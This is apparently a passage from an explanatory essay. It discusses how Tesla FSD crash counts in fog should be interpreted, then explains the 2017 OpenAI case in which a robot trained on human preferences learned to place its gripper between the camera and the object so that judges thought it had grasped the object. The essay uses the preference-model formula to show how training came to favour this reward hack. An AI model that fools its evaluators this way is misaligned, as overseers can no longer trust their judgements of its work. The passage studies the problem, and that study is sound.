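Dividing the nine crashes by the 3.2 million vehicles equipped with FSD would give a very small number with little meaning, because some owners may rarely use FSD or rarely drive in fog. Nine crashes would be one per 100,000 miles if FSD had covered 900,000 miles in glare, fog and dust, but one per 10 million if it had covered 90 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

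The count of nine may also be too low. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The count also leaves out cases where the software fails just as badly but an attentive driver brakes in time to avoid a crash. Judging whether FSD makes driving in fog more dangerous would also require the crash rate for similar cars driven in the same fog without FSD.

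The crashes show that the failure can kill people, even if its rate is unknown. A regulator can reasonably act on that, particularly if the cause is a design that millions of cars share.

### A gripper between the camera and the object

In the last case, the look-alike fooled people, and nobody had designed it. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) explains how to train programs by asking people which behaviour looks better. A simulated robot trained this way was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so the people judging the video thought it had succeeded.

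The projection formula explains how this is possible. A ball 50 mm wide and 1,000 mm away looks as wide as a 40 mm gap between two fingers at 800 mm. From the camera's position, the fingers seem to hold the ball, although they are 200 mm in front of it. The relevant change was in the spatial arrangement of the scene, which could not be seen from a single viewpoint.

The training method turned this ambiguity into a habit. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the details in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watch two short clips and choose the better one. A network called the reward model learns to give each moment of a clip a score, and if the scores of the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

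$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. The robot's control program then learns behavior that earns high scores. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, people will prefer each about half the time, and the best fit is $R_1 = R_2$. This holds even if the reward model receives the exact positions of the gripper and the ball, because the choices it is trained on don't distinguish the two grasps.

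When a real grasp and a convincing hover earn the same score, the easier one has the advantage. Suppose that early in training the robot manages a real grasp in 5% of its attempts and a convincing hover in 60%. Hovering earns the reward 12 times as often, so training reinforces it, even if the control program has no concept of deception.

An error rate measured before training would have been a poor predictor of the result. If people watched random movements of the gripper, they might mistake a hover for a grasp in only 1% of the clips. But training searches for movements that people rate highly, so the robot can end up making these misleading movements nearly all the time. An impostor who keeps trying new spoofs against a face lock exploits the same weakness, but here the search was part of the training.

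OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. A depth camera like the one in PointVLA, or a view from the side, would also have shown the gap between the fingers and the object. Such measures work until training produces an arrangement that looks right to every sensor. ARC's thought experiment about the diamond is an extreme version of this problem.
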